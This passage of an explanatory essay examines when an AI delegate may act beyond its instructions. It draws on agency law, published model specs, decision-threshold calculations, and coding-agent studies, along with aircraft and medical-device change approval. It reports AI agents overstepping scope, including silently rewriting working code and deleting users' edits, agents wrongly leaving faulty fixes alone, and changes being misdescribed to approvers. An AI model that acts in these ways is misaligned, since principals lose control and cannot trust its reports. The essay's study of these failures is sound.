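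The complaint about mindless obedience supports action only within the task. The assistant should find the typed 1.08, work out whether it is deliberate and make the new rate apply throughout the model, but the complaint doesn't give the assistant authority over shipping.

Sometimes, still, telling someone is no substitute for acting. Baier imagines a reader among strangers in the library stacks. If books topple and a stranger shoves the reader out of the way, the reader should be grateful, even for a bruise. The stranger had no time to ask. Suppose instead that a stranger grabs the reader from behind, does no harm, and explains that it was a lesson in being more careful. The reader would ask what business it was of hers. Both strangers had the reader's safety in mind, but on Baier's account the reader had trusted them with peace and safety at that moment, and the second took charge of the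 reader's long-term safety uninvited.

Speaking up can fail because the analyst doesn't pass the warning on or the director is too busy to read it. But if the director hears about the 5% losses and keeps 2%, that is an informed decision, which the original sign-off may not have been. How long a delegate should persist, and when it should stop work, depends on the expected harm from each option.

### What the law of agency allows

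American agency law draws a similar distinction between acting and telling the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. The rules for human agents are still a useful model, because courts and scholars have developed them over a long history of dealing with delegates who trusted their own judgment over their instructions.

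Section 2.02 of the *Restatement* defines *actual authority*, the legal counterpart of licence. An agent may do what the principal has expressly or implicitly asked for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act.

An agent acts with authority if it believes the principal wants the act done and that belief is reasonable, so an agent who reasonably misreads an unclear instruction has still acted with authority. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs, even if the words could support a more convenient one. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean in context. That person would take into account the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal,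 so an agent can't stretch a vague instruction to cover something it wanted to do anyway.

The agent also has to judge, when it acts, what the request covers. Suppose the analyst's request reasonably seemed to cover every 1.08 in the workbook, but the assistant then finds a note about the supplier's fixed rate. The assistant can no longer reasonably read the request as covering the cost formula, even though the analyst's words haven't changed.

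Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions, including those from people the principal has designated. An agent who goes further is liable for any resulting losses. The principal can ratify the unauthorized act afterwards, and will probably do so if it turned out well. Exceeding authority is therefore a bad risk for the agent, who may have to pay for any losses while the principal can keep any gains.

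An agent's duty to pass on information extends beyond the instructions. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The duty doesn't cover facts the agent must keep secret for someone else, and the principal can narrow it by telling the agent not to report certain things. The director could reasonably say "no comments on formula style, please", but the agent would need a much more specific instruction to withhold evidence that the profit forecast is $1.4 million too high.

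So a human analyst in the assistant's place would have no authority to change the 2%, but would probably have a duty to mention the 5%, even if that wasn't part of the assigned task.

The law also makes room for emergencies. Under section 47 of the *Restatement*'s second edition (1958), an agent may do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss to interests the principal put in its charge, but only if something unforeseen happens, the instructions don't cover it and the agent can't practicably reach the principal. An assistant in the middle of a conversation with the analyst can usually ask, so it will rarely meet the last condition.

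### Benefits nobody asked for

A delegate who oversteps often says that the principal ended up better off. English judges have heard this argument many times, usually in claims for payment. In *Taylor v Laird* (1856), Taylor had commanded a steamer on an expedition up the River Niger. He gave up the command partway through, helped to work the ship home and then claimed wages for that help. Chief Baron Pollock compared him to a person who cleans someone else's shoes without being asked: "what can the other do but put them on?" The claim failed because the owner hadn't known that Taylor was offering these services and had no chance to refuse them.

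The owner of the shoes has gained something, but wearing them doesn't show that the owner would have paid for the cleaning, because the only alternative was to go barefoot. A delegate who improves a file puts the principal in the same position. The director could keep using a workbook with a rebuilt shipping formula only because restoring the old formula would take longer, so the assistant should not count continued use as approval.

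In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886), the owner of a mortgaged life insurance policy paid a premium to keep the policy in force and later claimed the money back from the proceeds, ahead of the mortgage lender. The payment had been useful, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs," Lord Justice Bowen said, any more than a person can confer a benefit on someone against their will. He recognized an exception for salvage at sea, where the law rewards people who rescue ships and cargo.

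English law has other exceptions. For example, a person who watches the work, knows that the worker expects payment and could easily object may have to pay for it. These cases are about payment, so they do not establish that the work was wrongful, but the reason behind them is relevant here. People are entitled to decide how to use their own money and effort, and someone else's estimate of an improvement's value does not determine its value to them.

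Legal systems descended from Roman law give more protection to people who act for an absent person without authority. The doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs, lets them recover reasonable expenses. The standard example is a neighbour who repairs a storm-damaged roof while the owner is abroad. The conditions in Germany's Civil Code would be fair rules for any delegate. Section 677 requires the person who intervenes to act as the owner's interests require, in line with the owner's actual or presumed wishes. Section 681 requires them to tell the owner as soon as they can and to wait for a decision unless delay would be dangerous.

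Under section 683, people who take on a job for an owner without being asked can recover their expenses if doing so matched the owner's interests and wishes. If they should have realized that the owner wouldn't want their help, section 678 makes them liable for any resulting damage, even if they did the work carefully. People who act to avert imminent danger are liable only for intentional harm and gross negligence.

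Roman jurists had already noticed the problem of hidden reasons. In a passage in Justinian's *Digest*, Ulpian allows a claim to someone who props up a building, even if it later burns down, because the work was useful when it began. But he also reports the case of an owner who had abandoned a building because it wasn't worth the cost of repair. Someone who repairs that building has no claim, even though the two buildings might look equally neglected from the street.

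The civil-law rule permits a delegate to take the smallest step that will keep the principal's options open. Suppose an assistant working overnight, with nobody to ask, finds that the account number on a payment due at midnight doesn't match the one on the supplier's latest invoice. If it has the power to pause payments, holding this one until morning is like covering the damaged roof. Replacing the account number and sending the money would mean deciding whom to pay, and the invoice might be a forgery.

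### What AI companies ask of their models

Companies that build AI systems now publish their own rules on these questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October 2025, took the strictest line. It called for a "scope of autonomy", understood by both the user and the assistant, that covers which goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The product's design could set the scope, or the user and assistant could negotiate it, as a consulting firm does before starting a job. The assistant had to stay within the scope even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest, and OpenAI wrote that "No exceptions apply." If a wider scope would produce substantially better results, the assistant should say so and seek approval.

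That is close to the law of agency, and one of OpenAI's examples closely resembles Baier's friend. If a user is having difficulties with a colleague, the assistant can suggest ways of dealing with them, but it should never message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI also recognised that a scope so narrow that trivial actions need several confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically.

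*Side effects* are consequences beyond the objective, such as spending money, deleting files or changing documents outside the task. The 2025 version told the assistant to minimise these, to prefer steps it could easily reverse, and to avoid lasting "bad surprises". It could "politely push back" on a request that seemed against the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in August 2026 and reorganized it on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. However, OpenAI moved the principle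 on side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regretted this change, but also reported an AI model's view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already permit.

The new text addresses both errors a delegate can make. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails when users most need its abilities, in cases they did not fully anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. A model should raise considerations that might change the user's mind, without treating its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. This rules out the tempting defence that the director would surely agree to changing the 2%.

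Anthropic's constitution, dated 21 January 2026, relies less on a defined scope. Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules can't cover every situation, although they accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. They ask Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants an essay to flow better, for example, probably doesn't want changes to its content. A user who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to run properly, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" other bugs it comes across.

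By writing "not necessarily", Askell and colleagues leave Claude a little discretion to fix a second bug, and the right choice would depend on what else it could tell about the user's wishes. OpenAI's 2025 rule allowed no discretion once the bug was outside the agreed scope. The two companies agree more closely about what an assistant should do when it disagrees with the user. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do it the user's way. Anthropic also holds that being unhelpful is never automatically "safe".

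In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it had not yet used in training. According to THE Journal's article that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to let a task fail rather than work around the rules. This applies directly to a delegate that can't do its job within its licence, and less directly to one that can do the job and wants to do more.

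Under either OpenAI's or Anthropic's text, the assistant should update the rate, deal with the typed 1.08, leave the shipping formula alone and tell the analyst about the customer losses. Publishing a norm doesn't guarantee that models will follow it, because their behaviour depends on how the companies train them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its text that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude.

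## Choosing whether to leave, report, ask or change

The assistant is not authorized to rebuild the shipping formula, but it still has to decide what to do with the idea. It can leave the formula alone, replace it without telling anyone, replace it and have somebody review the workbook again, or report the idea and make the change only if the principal agrees. A rough calculation shows how much these options differ and under what conditions a different one would be best.

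### The four options in numbers

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the finance team wants the lookup table, which would then gain 10 points by making maintenance easier. If the team doesn't want it, the change loses 15 points, because somebody has to work out what happened and put the old formula back. The rewrite also has a 3% chance of introducing an error, such as a wrong price for one weight band, and an error in a forecast the board is using loses 500 points. A second review catches 80% of errors but loses 4 points. Reporting the idea loses 1 point, for the time the team spends reading and answering it.

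Leaving the formula alone scores 0. A silent change scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 − 0.03 × 500 = −12.5. If somebody reviews the workbook again, the expected loss from errors falls from 15 points to 3, but the review subtracts 4, so the total is 7 − 4.5 − 3 − 4 = −4.5. If the assistant reports first, it loses 1 point every time but makes and reviews the change only when the team says yes, so the total is −1 + 0.7 × (10 − 3 − 4) = 1.1.

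Reporting first scores highest, but only slightly above doing nothing. Making the change silently would be a net loss even if the team were certain to want the table, because the expected 15-point loss from errors exceeds the 10-point benefit.

The calculation assumes that a review catches errors but not unwanted changes. A reviewer who checks that the new table gives the right prices will usually approve it even if nobody wanted one. If the reviewer also rejected unwanted changes, changing first would be worth 0.9, almost as much as asking. A pull request can work this way if reviewers feel free to reject correct code that nobody needed.

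It also assumes that a principal who is asked judges correctly. If the analyst agreed to everything, asking would be worth −5.5, which is worse than making the change and having it reviewed. Asking is better than leaving the formula alone only if the analyst accepts no more than about one in six unwanted changes. If users approve everything automatically, as OpenAI worries they might, asking may therefore do no good at all.

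Now suppose the assistant can check its work much better. Shipping prices depend on a limited number of weight bands and destinations, so it can run the old and new formulas on every combination and compare the answers. Suppose this check catches every error and lowers the payoff by 0.1 points. Suppose also that the team asks for lookup tables in its style guide, which raises the chance that it wants one here to 95%. Changing the formula and re-checking it is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 − 0.1 = 8.65. Reporting first is worth −1 + 0.95 × (10 − 0.1) = 8.405.

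| Option | Ordinary review, 70% chance the change is wanted | Complete checker, 95% chance the change is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |
| Change it silently, with no check | −12.5 | −6.25 |
| Change it and re-check it | −4.5 | 8.65 |
| Report it, and change it only if the principal agrees | 1.1 | 8.405 |

Changing first is better than asking when the expected loss from an unwanted change is smaller than the loss from asking, which is 1 point. The expected loss is the probability that the change is unwanted, multiplied by the total loss if it is, including the time spent checking it and any errors that slip through. With ordinary review, this is 0.3 × (15 + 7) = 6.6 points, so asking is much better. With the complete checker and the style guide, it is 0.05 × 15.1, or about 0.76 points, so changing first is slightly better.

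The 10 points of benefit don't appear in that comparison because, if the team wants the change, it gets them whether or not the assistant asks first. Whether the assistant can justify skipping the question therefore depends on how sure it is that the team wants the change and how much harm the change would do if the team didn't want it, not on how good the improvement is.

Neither the checker nor the style guide alone would have reversed the ranking, though the style guide would have come close. With only the checker, at a 70% chance, changing first would be worth 2.4 and asking 5.93. With only the style guide, changing first would be worth 1.75 and asking 1.85. If asking carried a penalty of more than 2.1 points in the original example, perhaps because the director was about to go into the board meeting, the assistant would do best to leave the formula alone. The assistant can often reduce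 this penalty by putting several ideas into one short note at the end of the job.

A lead of a quarter of a point doesn't give the assistant authority it lacked before. But if the same small, safe change comes up every week, the team can approve that kind of change in advance, as formal change classes do, so the assistant doesn't have to ask each time.

### Thresholds for asking and acting

This way of choosing has been around since the 1990s. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on that probability. Horvitz calculated the expected value of each option and found the two probabilities at which the best choice changes.

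The shipping formula has the same two thresholds. With ordinary review, the assistant should leave the formula alone if the chance that the team wants the change is below about 33%, ask if it is between 33% and about 95.5%, and change the formula and send it for review if it is higher. With the complete checker, asking is best between about 10% and 93%. Better checking therefore means the assistant should mention many more improvements, but make very few more without asking.

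Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the program should require stronger evidence before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the program can act on weaker evidence. LookOut's mistakes did little harm because a user could close an unwanted calendar window in a second. A delegate editing approved work also has to allow for errors that nobody sees, which is why the 500 points matter so much in the example.

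### How small risks add up

An assistant that finds one formula to tidy will often find ten. If each edit has an independent 3% chance of introducing an error, ten edits have about a 26% chance of introducing at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and the chance passes 50% at the twenty-third edit. If somebody reviews each edit and catches 80% of the errors, the chance that any error remains after ten edits drops to about 6%, but the ten reviews use 40 points.

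Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up over a long series of edits. They gave 19 AI models real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music, and asked for edits that another instruction could reverse. A model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. The merged ledger should match the original, so any difference is damage. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

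The average doesn't show that the models got through many round trips almost perfectly and then lost a large amount in one. Laban and colleagues counted a fall of at least 10 points out of 100 in a single round trip as a critical failure, and these failures accounted for about 80% of the damage. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip and 55.2% had at least one by the tenth.

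If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, the figure by the tenth would have been about 78%. The simple formula therefore overstates the risk here, probably because failures cluster in documents that are hard to edit. The tasks were also much more demanding than replacing a formula, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. But seeing the first few edits go well tells a person less than it seems to. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

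### Reading preferences from the existing work

The calculation depends heavily on the chance that the principal wants a change. An assistant working alone has to estimate that chance, and it can do so partly from the work itself, because people have usually arranged it the way they like, or at least avoided arrangements they dislike. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm.

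In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. There is a vase on the direct route, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she does care and go around the vase.

Shah and colleagues represent Alice's preferences as a set of weights, one for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. They assume that she usually picks actions that score well on those weights, with some randomness. The robot hasn't seen any of her actions, so for each possible set of weights it considers every sequence of actions that could have produced the room it sees, and adds up their probabilities:

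p(current state | weights) = Σ p(history | weights), summed over all histories that end in the current state

The robot then looks for the weights that make the current state most likely, taking into account any prior beliefs about them. It adds the resulting preferences to the task Alice gave it, using a number to set how much the task counts.

Suppose someone who didn't care about vases would break this one on one trip in ten. An intact vase after a single trip is weak evidence that Alice is careful, because a careless person would leave it intact 90% of the time. A careless person would make 50 trips without breaking it only about 0.5% of the time, so an intact vase after that many trips is strong evidence that she is careful.

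Inferring Alice's preferences from the state of the room worked better than keeping everything the same. In one test, Shah and colleagues penalized a robot for any difference from the room's original state. The room contained a moving toy train, and the robot immediately broke it so that it would stay in the same place. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running. Robots designed to avoid side effects treated using up a battery as harm, so they let the train stop if the instructions didn't mention it. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences saw that the train was running and one battery was missing, so it put in the other.

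*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a robot that sees an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have avoided the carpet. The paper also suggests a simpler approach, treating the current state as something the person chose from all the possible states. This is nearly true of approved work, since a director who signs off on a workbook has accepted that version when others were possible.

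The inference can fail in several ways, most of which have a counterpart in the workbook. The most important failure occurs when something survives because nobody went near it. Shah and colleagues put a vase far from Alice's route but on the robot's, and told the robot where she had started. She could not reasonably have broken the vase, so its survival showed nothing about her preferences, and the robot walked straight through it. The 2% customer loss may also have survived three annual reviews because nobody opened the sheet. A delegate should therefore ask whether people had occasion to change something before treating its survival as a choice.

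Not knowing where Alice had started made the robot more careful. It considered routes on which she would have passed the vase, and so it avoided the vase. That is reasonable when avoiding a vase takes only a few extra steps, but the same caution towards a figure in a forecast would leave a mistake uncorrected.

The robot also has to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it can misjudge what she is trying to do. Two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest that Alice likes collecting apples, but the same two apples after a whole day suggest that she doesn't much care about collecting them.

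This method can't detect that people want something they didn't bring about, such as oxygen in the air. A workbook can also cause the reverse error, because a default setting can look like a decision. The state also gives no way to separate things that always occur together. In the battery test, the robot concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because that explained the missing battery as well as her wish to keep the train running did.

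Finally, preferences inferred from the current state usually favour keeping it, while a task usually requires changing it. Shah and colleagues added the two together, but suggested that the robot should perhaps tell Alice about the conflict and ask her. Their experiments used small grid worlds in which the robot knew the rules and the researchers had chosen the relevant features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with more complicated movements, which could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of someone performing it.

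*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found that coding agents followed the conventions of the code around them over their own usual habits, and that nearby code mattered more than how often a convention appeared elsewhere in the project. A written statement of priorities redirected them more effectively than examples of a new approach. If a principal wants a delegate to stop following an old pattern, it is safer to say so than to change one instance and hope the delegate notices.

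Written instructions can be out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents worked on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the old instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to follow the code, no agent rewrote existing code in any run, and both Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code reported the conflicts they found in every run.

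### When agents leave a conflicting edit in place

A delegate that treats existing work as a guide to what people want will also preserve their mistakes. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, tested something close to this with the SWE-Touch benchmark. Users of coding agents often edit the same files while the agent works, and in one collection of real sessions, 59% included changes by the user. SWE-Touch measures what happens when such a change interferes with the task.

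Tan and colleagues took 200 bug reports with known fixes from open-source Python projects. They ran three AI models on each problem to find the lines of code that mattered, then had a separate AI agent write a small edit near those lines. The edits averaged seven lines and resembled the work of a confident developer who had misunderstood the problem. For 150 problems, they confirmed that the known fix passed the tests on its own but failed with the edit in place. For another 42, the edit changed the code so much that the known fix could no longer be applied. They found no suitable edit for the remaining eight and used only messages for those.

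The benchmark software inserted the edit into the agent's files when the agent read or changed the relevant lines, up to three times in a run. A simulated user sent a message each time, first asking the agent to build on the edit, then claiming to have already checked that part of the code, and finally insisting that the agent stop reverting or rewriting it.

When users interfered, the average share of problems solved across nine models fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest drops, from 80.5% to 79.2% and from 85.2% to 83.3%. Qwen3-Coder-480B had the largest, from 57.2% to 40.7%. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when it worked alone and eighth when users interfered, so some models' results alone were a poor predictor of their results with interference.

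Tan and colleagues then examined 526 runs that failed on problems the same model had solved without interference. The conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of these failed runs. In a separate sample of 90 runs, agents worked against the last edit in 64, but 18 of those 64 still failed.

One problem came from Django, a widely used web framework, where a renaming operation saved its result to the wrong database. The simulated user added lines that stopped the operation early for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 corrected the save command but left the user's lines above it, so the correction never ran on the databases that needed it. Claude Opus 4.8 failed differently on another Django problem. It dismissed the user's messages as an attempt to manipulate it and wrote the right fix, but never removed the user's code, and the file ended up with three copies.

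The two strongest models were less reliable on longer jobs. On 25 problems from a harder benchmark, DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 10 points and GPT 5.5's by 8. Neither model's score fell on 25 problems from another, SWE-Bench Pro. With two runs per problem, one run changes a score by 2 points, so these figures are less certain than the main result.

Much of the trouble came from the edited code itself rather than the messages sent with it. When the researchers inserted the edits without any message, all four models they tested still did worse, by between 1 and 9.5 points, and messages without edits had little consistent effect. Some agents may have missed the conflict rather than been too deferential. Small edits that helped with the task left the average score almost unchanged, so the presence of somebody else's edit does not by itself explain the lower scores.

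SWE-Touch also can't show how agents treat a sign-off. The user had just written the edits and vouched for them, but nobody had approved a particular version as correct, and the instruction to keep the edit contradicted the same user's request to fix the bug. Passing the tests required fixing the bug, so an agent that stopped and told the user "your edit prevents the repair you asked for" would have failed, while one that silently deleted the user's code against a direct instruction could have passed. A real user might well prefer the agent that stopped.

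The experiment does show that keeping existing code can prevent the delegate from doing the job it was given. If an edit blocks the requested repair, the delegate has to resolve the conflict or report that the job isn't finished, because resolving it is not an optional improvement. This is also a risk for any training method that rewards agents for not reverting users' edits.

### Why a general instruction to hold back is not enough

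Telling an agent to be more cautious can lead it to skip necessary changes instead of making unnecessary ones. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the program alone, but they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases.

When asked to fix a bug that had already been fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone 65% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 60.5% without extra instructions. Telling them to reproduce the bug before fixing it didn't help, and GPT-5.4 mini got worse. Also telling them to report that the bug was gone and make no changes if they couldn't reproduce it raised the figures to 80.5% and 88.5%. Sonnet noticed that the bug was already fixed about equally often under both instructions, so the improvement came from telling the models that doing nothing could count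 as success.

Gloaguen and colleagues then gave the two models 150 problems where an earlier fix was faulty. Without the extra instruction, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in about 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in about 77%. The instruction, which had worked well on bugs that were already fixed, raised these rates to about 81% and 94%. Agents told they could stop also stopped when someone else's fix only looked complete.

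A delegate therefore needs a way to choose a response to each defect. Agents that checked the work's history were more likely to recognise a finished repair, but a record of a bug fix doesn't show that the fix works.

### A rule for suspected defects

The earlier calculation gave leaving the formula alone a value of 0 because the old formula works, but leaving a suspected defect alone can do harm. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the 2% customer loss is a mistake, and that a forecast with the wrong figure is worth −200 points to the company, whether the wrong figure is 2% or 5%. Saying nothing is then worth −120. Silently changing the figure to 5% is worth −80, because there is a 40% chance that the director was right. If the assistant reports the mismatch and the director judges it correctly in time, the value is about −1.

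At these stakes, reporting a suspected mistake is worthwhile even if the chance that it's real is only 1%. But a delegate shouldn't list every faint suspicion, because a reader who has seen forty of them may skip a serious one. The report should start with the serious suspicions and give the evidence for each. Matters of taste can go at the end or be left out.

A reasonable rule is to report a suspected defect that matters and leave the approved work unchanged until somebody with authority answers. If serious harm is likely before anyone can answer, the delegate should instead take the smallest step within its power that prevents the harm and that the principal can undo, and tell the principal immediately.

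*Severity* determines how hard the delegate should try to get an answer. A line in the closing note is enough for a misspelled heading. The assistant should open its reply to the analyst with the customer loss, including the three years of 5% losses and the effect on profit, and ask that the director see it. If the board meeting is approaching and no one has answered, the assistant should raise the problem again, with the director if it can, because it satisfies the duty to inform only if the warning has a fair chance of reaching the person who can act on it.

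*Reversibility* can count for or against making a change, and a delegate should judge it by what people will do with the work before they discover the change. Adding a visible note beside the 2% is easy to undo, and so is preparing a second copy of the forecast that uses 5%. Overwriting the approved figure in the shared workbook is easy to undo only if somebody knows to check the version history for the old one. Once the board has hired people based on the new figure, restoring the old one doesn't undo those hires.

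*Time pressure* is a reason to act only if waiting causes harm. If an analyst wants the new exchange rate by five o'clock, the assistant can deliver it on time and attach its question about customer losses. If the assistant's next step is to send the forecast to the board, and the suspected mistake could change the board's decision, it should hold the message and ask. Delay can also cause harm, for example if the company would miss a legal deadline, so the assistant should weigh that risk before pausing.

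The right choice often depends on *whether the principal can be reached*. If the analyst doesn't answer, the assistant should look for someone else with authority before it acts alone. The case for waiting is much stronger if the only way to prevent the harm is an irreversible change, because the assistant may be wrong about both the defect and the remedy. It can still refuse to carry out the next step if that step would cause serious harm.

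When a defect blocks the requested job, as the conflicting edits did in SWE-Touch, the delegate should repair it if the request clearly covers the repair, and say what it removed. If the principal has told it to keep the conflicting part, the delegate should explain that it can't follow both instructions and ask which takes priority. Until it gets an answer, it shouldn't present the work as complete.

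Once the director has seen the 5% losses and decided to keep 2%, the assistant should use 2%. It can record that the director considered the question, so the next delegate doesn't ask it again. The assistant should raise it again only if new evidence appears, such as losses of 7% this year.

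## Putting a change through approval again

Once the assistant puts the new exchange rate into the workbook, the company has a forecast that nobody has approved. The finance director could review all of it again, but few directors would do that carefully every time a number changes. Builders, aircraft manufacturers and medical device companies have the same problem with approved designs. They usually seek approval for the change alone, which works only if whoever made the change describes it honestly.

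### Pointing out what the approver didn't ask for

In American construction, a contractor sends the architect *shop drawings* before making a staircase or a steel frame. These show in detail how the contractor plans to make it. The architect often asks for corrections, and the contractor sends a revised set. An architect who asked for a thicker handrail will look at the handrail and may not notice that the contractor has also moved a bolt.

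Section 3.12.9 of the American Institute of Architects' standard contract terms, *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (A201, 2017), requires the contractor to draw specific attention to any revisions the architect didn't request. Otherwise, the architect's approval "shall not apply to such revisions". If a contractor moves a bolt without pointing it out, the architect's stamp on the drawing doesn't approve the move. By the same rule, if the assistant rebuilt the shipping formula and described the file only as "updated for the new rate", the director's approval would not cover the formula.

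Section 3.12.8 covers *deviations*, where a drawing departs from the contract. Suppose the contract calls for stainless steel bolts and the drawing shows galvanized ones. Even if the architect approves the drawing, the contractor is still responsible for the wrong bolts unless two conditions are met. The contractor must have specifically pointed out the bolts when it submitted the drawing, and either the architect must have accepted them in writing as a minor change or the contract must have been formally changed to allow them. The contractor also remains responsible for mistakes in its own drawings after the architect approves them.

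Article 7 of the AIA terms sets out who must agree to a change in the work. The architect alone can order a *minor change*, in writing, if it fits the intent of the contract and affects neither the price nor the completion date. Other changes normally need a *change order*, in which the owner, architect and contractor agree on the change and any adjustment to the price and schedule. If the contractor hasn't agreed to those adjustments, the owner and architect can sign a *construction change directive*, and the contractor must start the work while the parties settle the price.

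An architect could abuse this system by calling a change minor when it will cost the contractor money. A contractor that suspects this must say so and hold off on the work, because it loses its claim to extra money or time if it goes ahead without giving notice. Both sides therefore have a reason to argue before the work is done. But the test is better at catching expensive changes than dangerous ones. An unsafe change may add no cost or time, and then only the vaguer condition about the contract's intent could rule it out.

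Under section 6.2.2 of the terms, a contractor must also report any apparent defects in another contractor's work before building on it. If it reports none, it has acknowledged that the earlier work is fit to build on, although it isn't responsible for defects that weren't apparent. A delegate that doesn't report a suspect figure usually escapes blame, but under a rule like this one it would share the blame.

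### Sorting changes by risk

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each aircraft model sold in the United States. Section 21.93 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations classifies most changes to that design as *minor* or *major*. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and all other changes are major.

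A manufacturer can approve minor changes by a method the FAA accepts, before it sends the agency any supporting data. For a major change, it has to show that the changed design meets the applicable requirements and get approval. The manufacturer usually proposes whether a change is minor or major, and some manufacturers employ staff whom the FAA has authorized to make that decision on its behalf. The people who decide whether a change has an "appreciable" effect may therefore work for the manufacturer, which would save time and money if the change were classed as minor.

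A company can also classify a change correctly and still play it down. Boeing and the FAA treated the 737 MAX as a major change to an approved design. In 2020 the U.S. Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had presented MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, as a modification of an existing system that would act only in limited conditions. The FAA did not examine it closely. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more control over the tail, but did not send the FAA certification documents describing the revision. The agency's flight test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers said they did not. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

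American rules for medical devices rely even more on the manufacturer's judgement. Many devices reach the market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under section 807.81 of Title 21, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets that test. If it decides no submission is needed, it records its reasons in its own files, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might not see until an inspection.

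The rule also applies to improvements. In its 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, the FDA advises that a manufacturer will probably need a new submission for a change intended to make the device significantly safer or more effective. A large enough benefit is a reason for someone else to review the change, because changes with such large effects can often do a lot of harm too.

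The Guidant case shows how a company can misuse its power to describe a change. Guidant made an implanted defibrillator, a device that restores a normal heartbeat with an electric shock. It changed the design in 2002 because some units could short-circuit, and in 2003 it told the FDA that the changes did not affect safety or effectiveness. According to the U.S. Justice Department, Guidant pleaded guilty to charges over its reports about this device and another, and in 2011 a court ordered it to pay more than $296 million. The repair may have been good, but by describing it as unimportant, Guidant hid the defect in devices already implanted in patients.

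### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Software that learns from data may need an update every few months, which would mean frequent submissions to the FDA. At the end of 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

In its 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers to include in the plan a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing an update only if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. An update that found 93% would fail, even if it was faster. A plan to "improve performance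 as appropriate" would authorize almost anything, so the FDA wants changes specific enough for the manufacturer to test.

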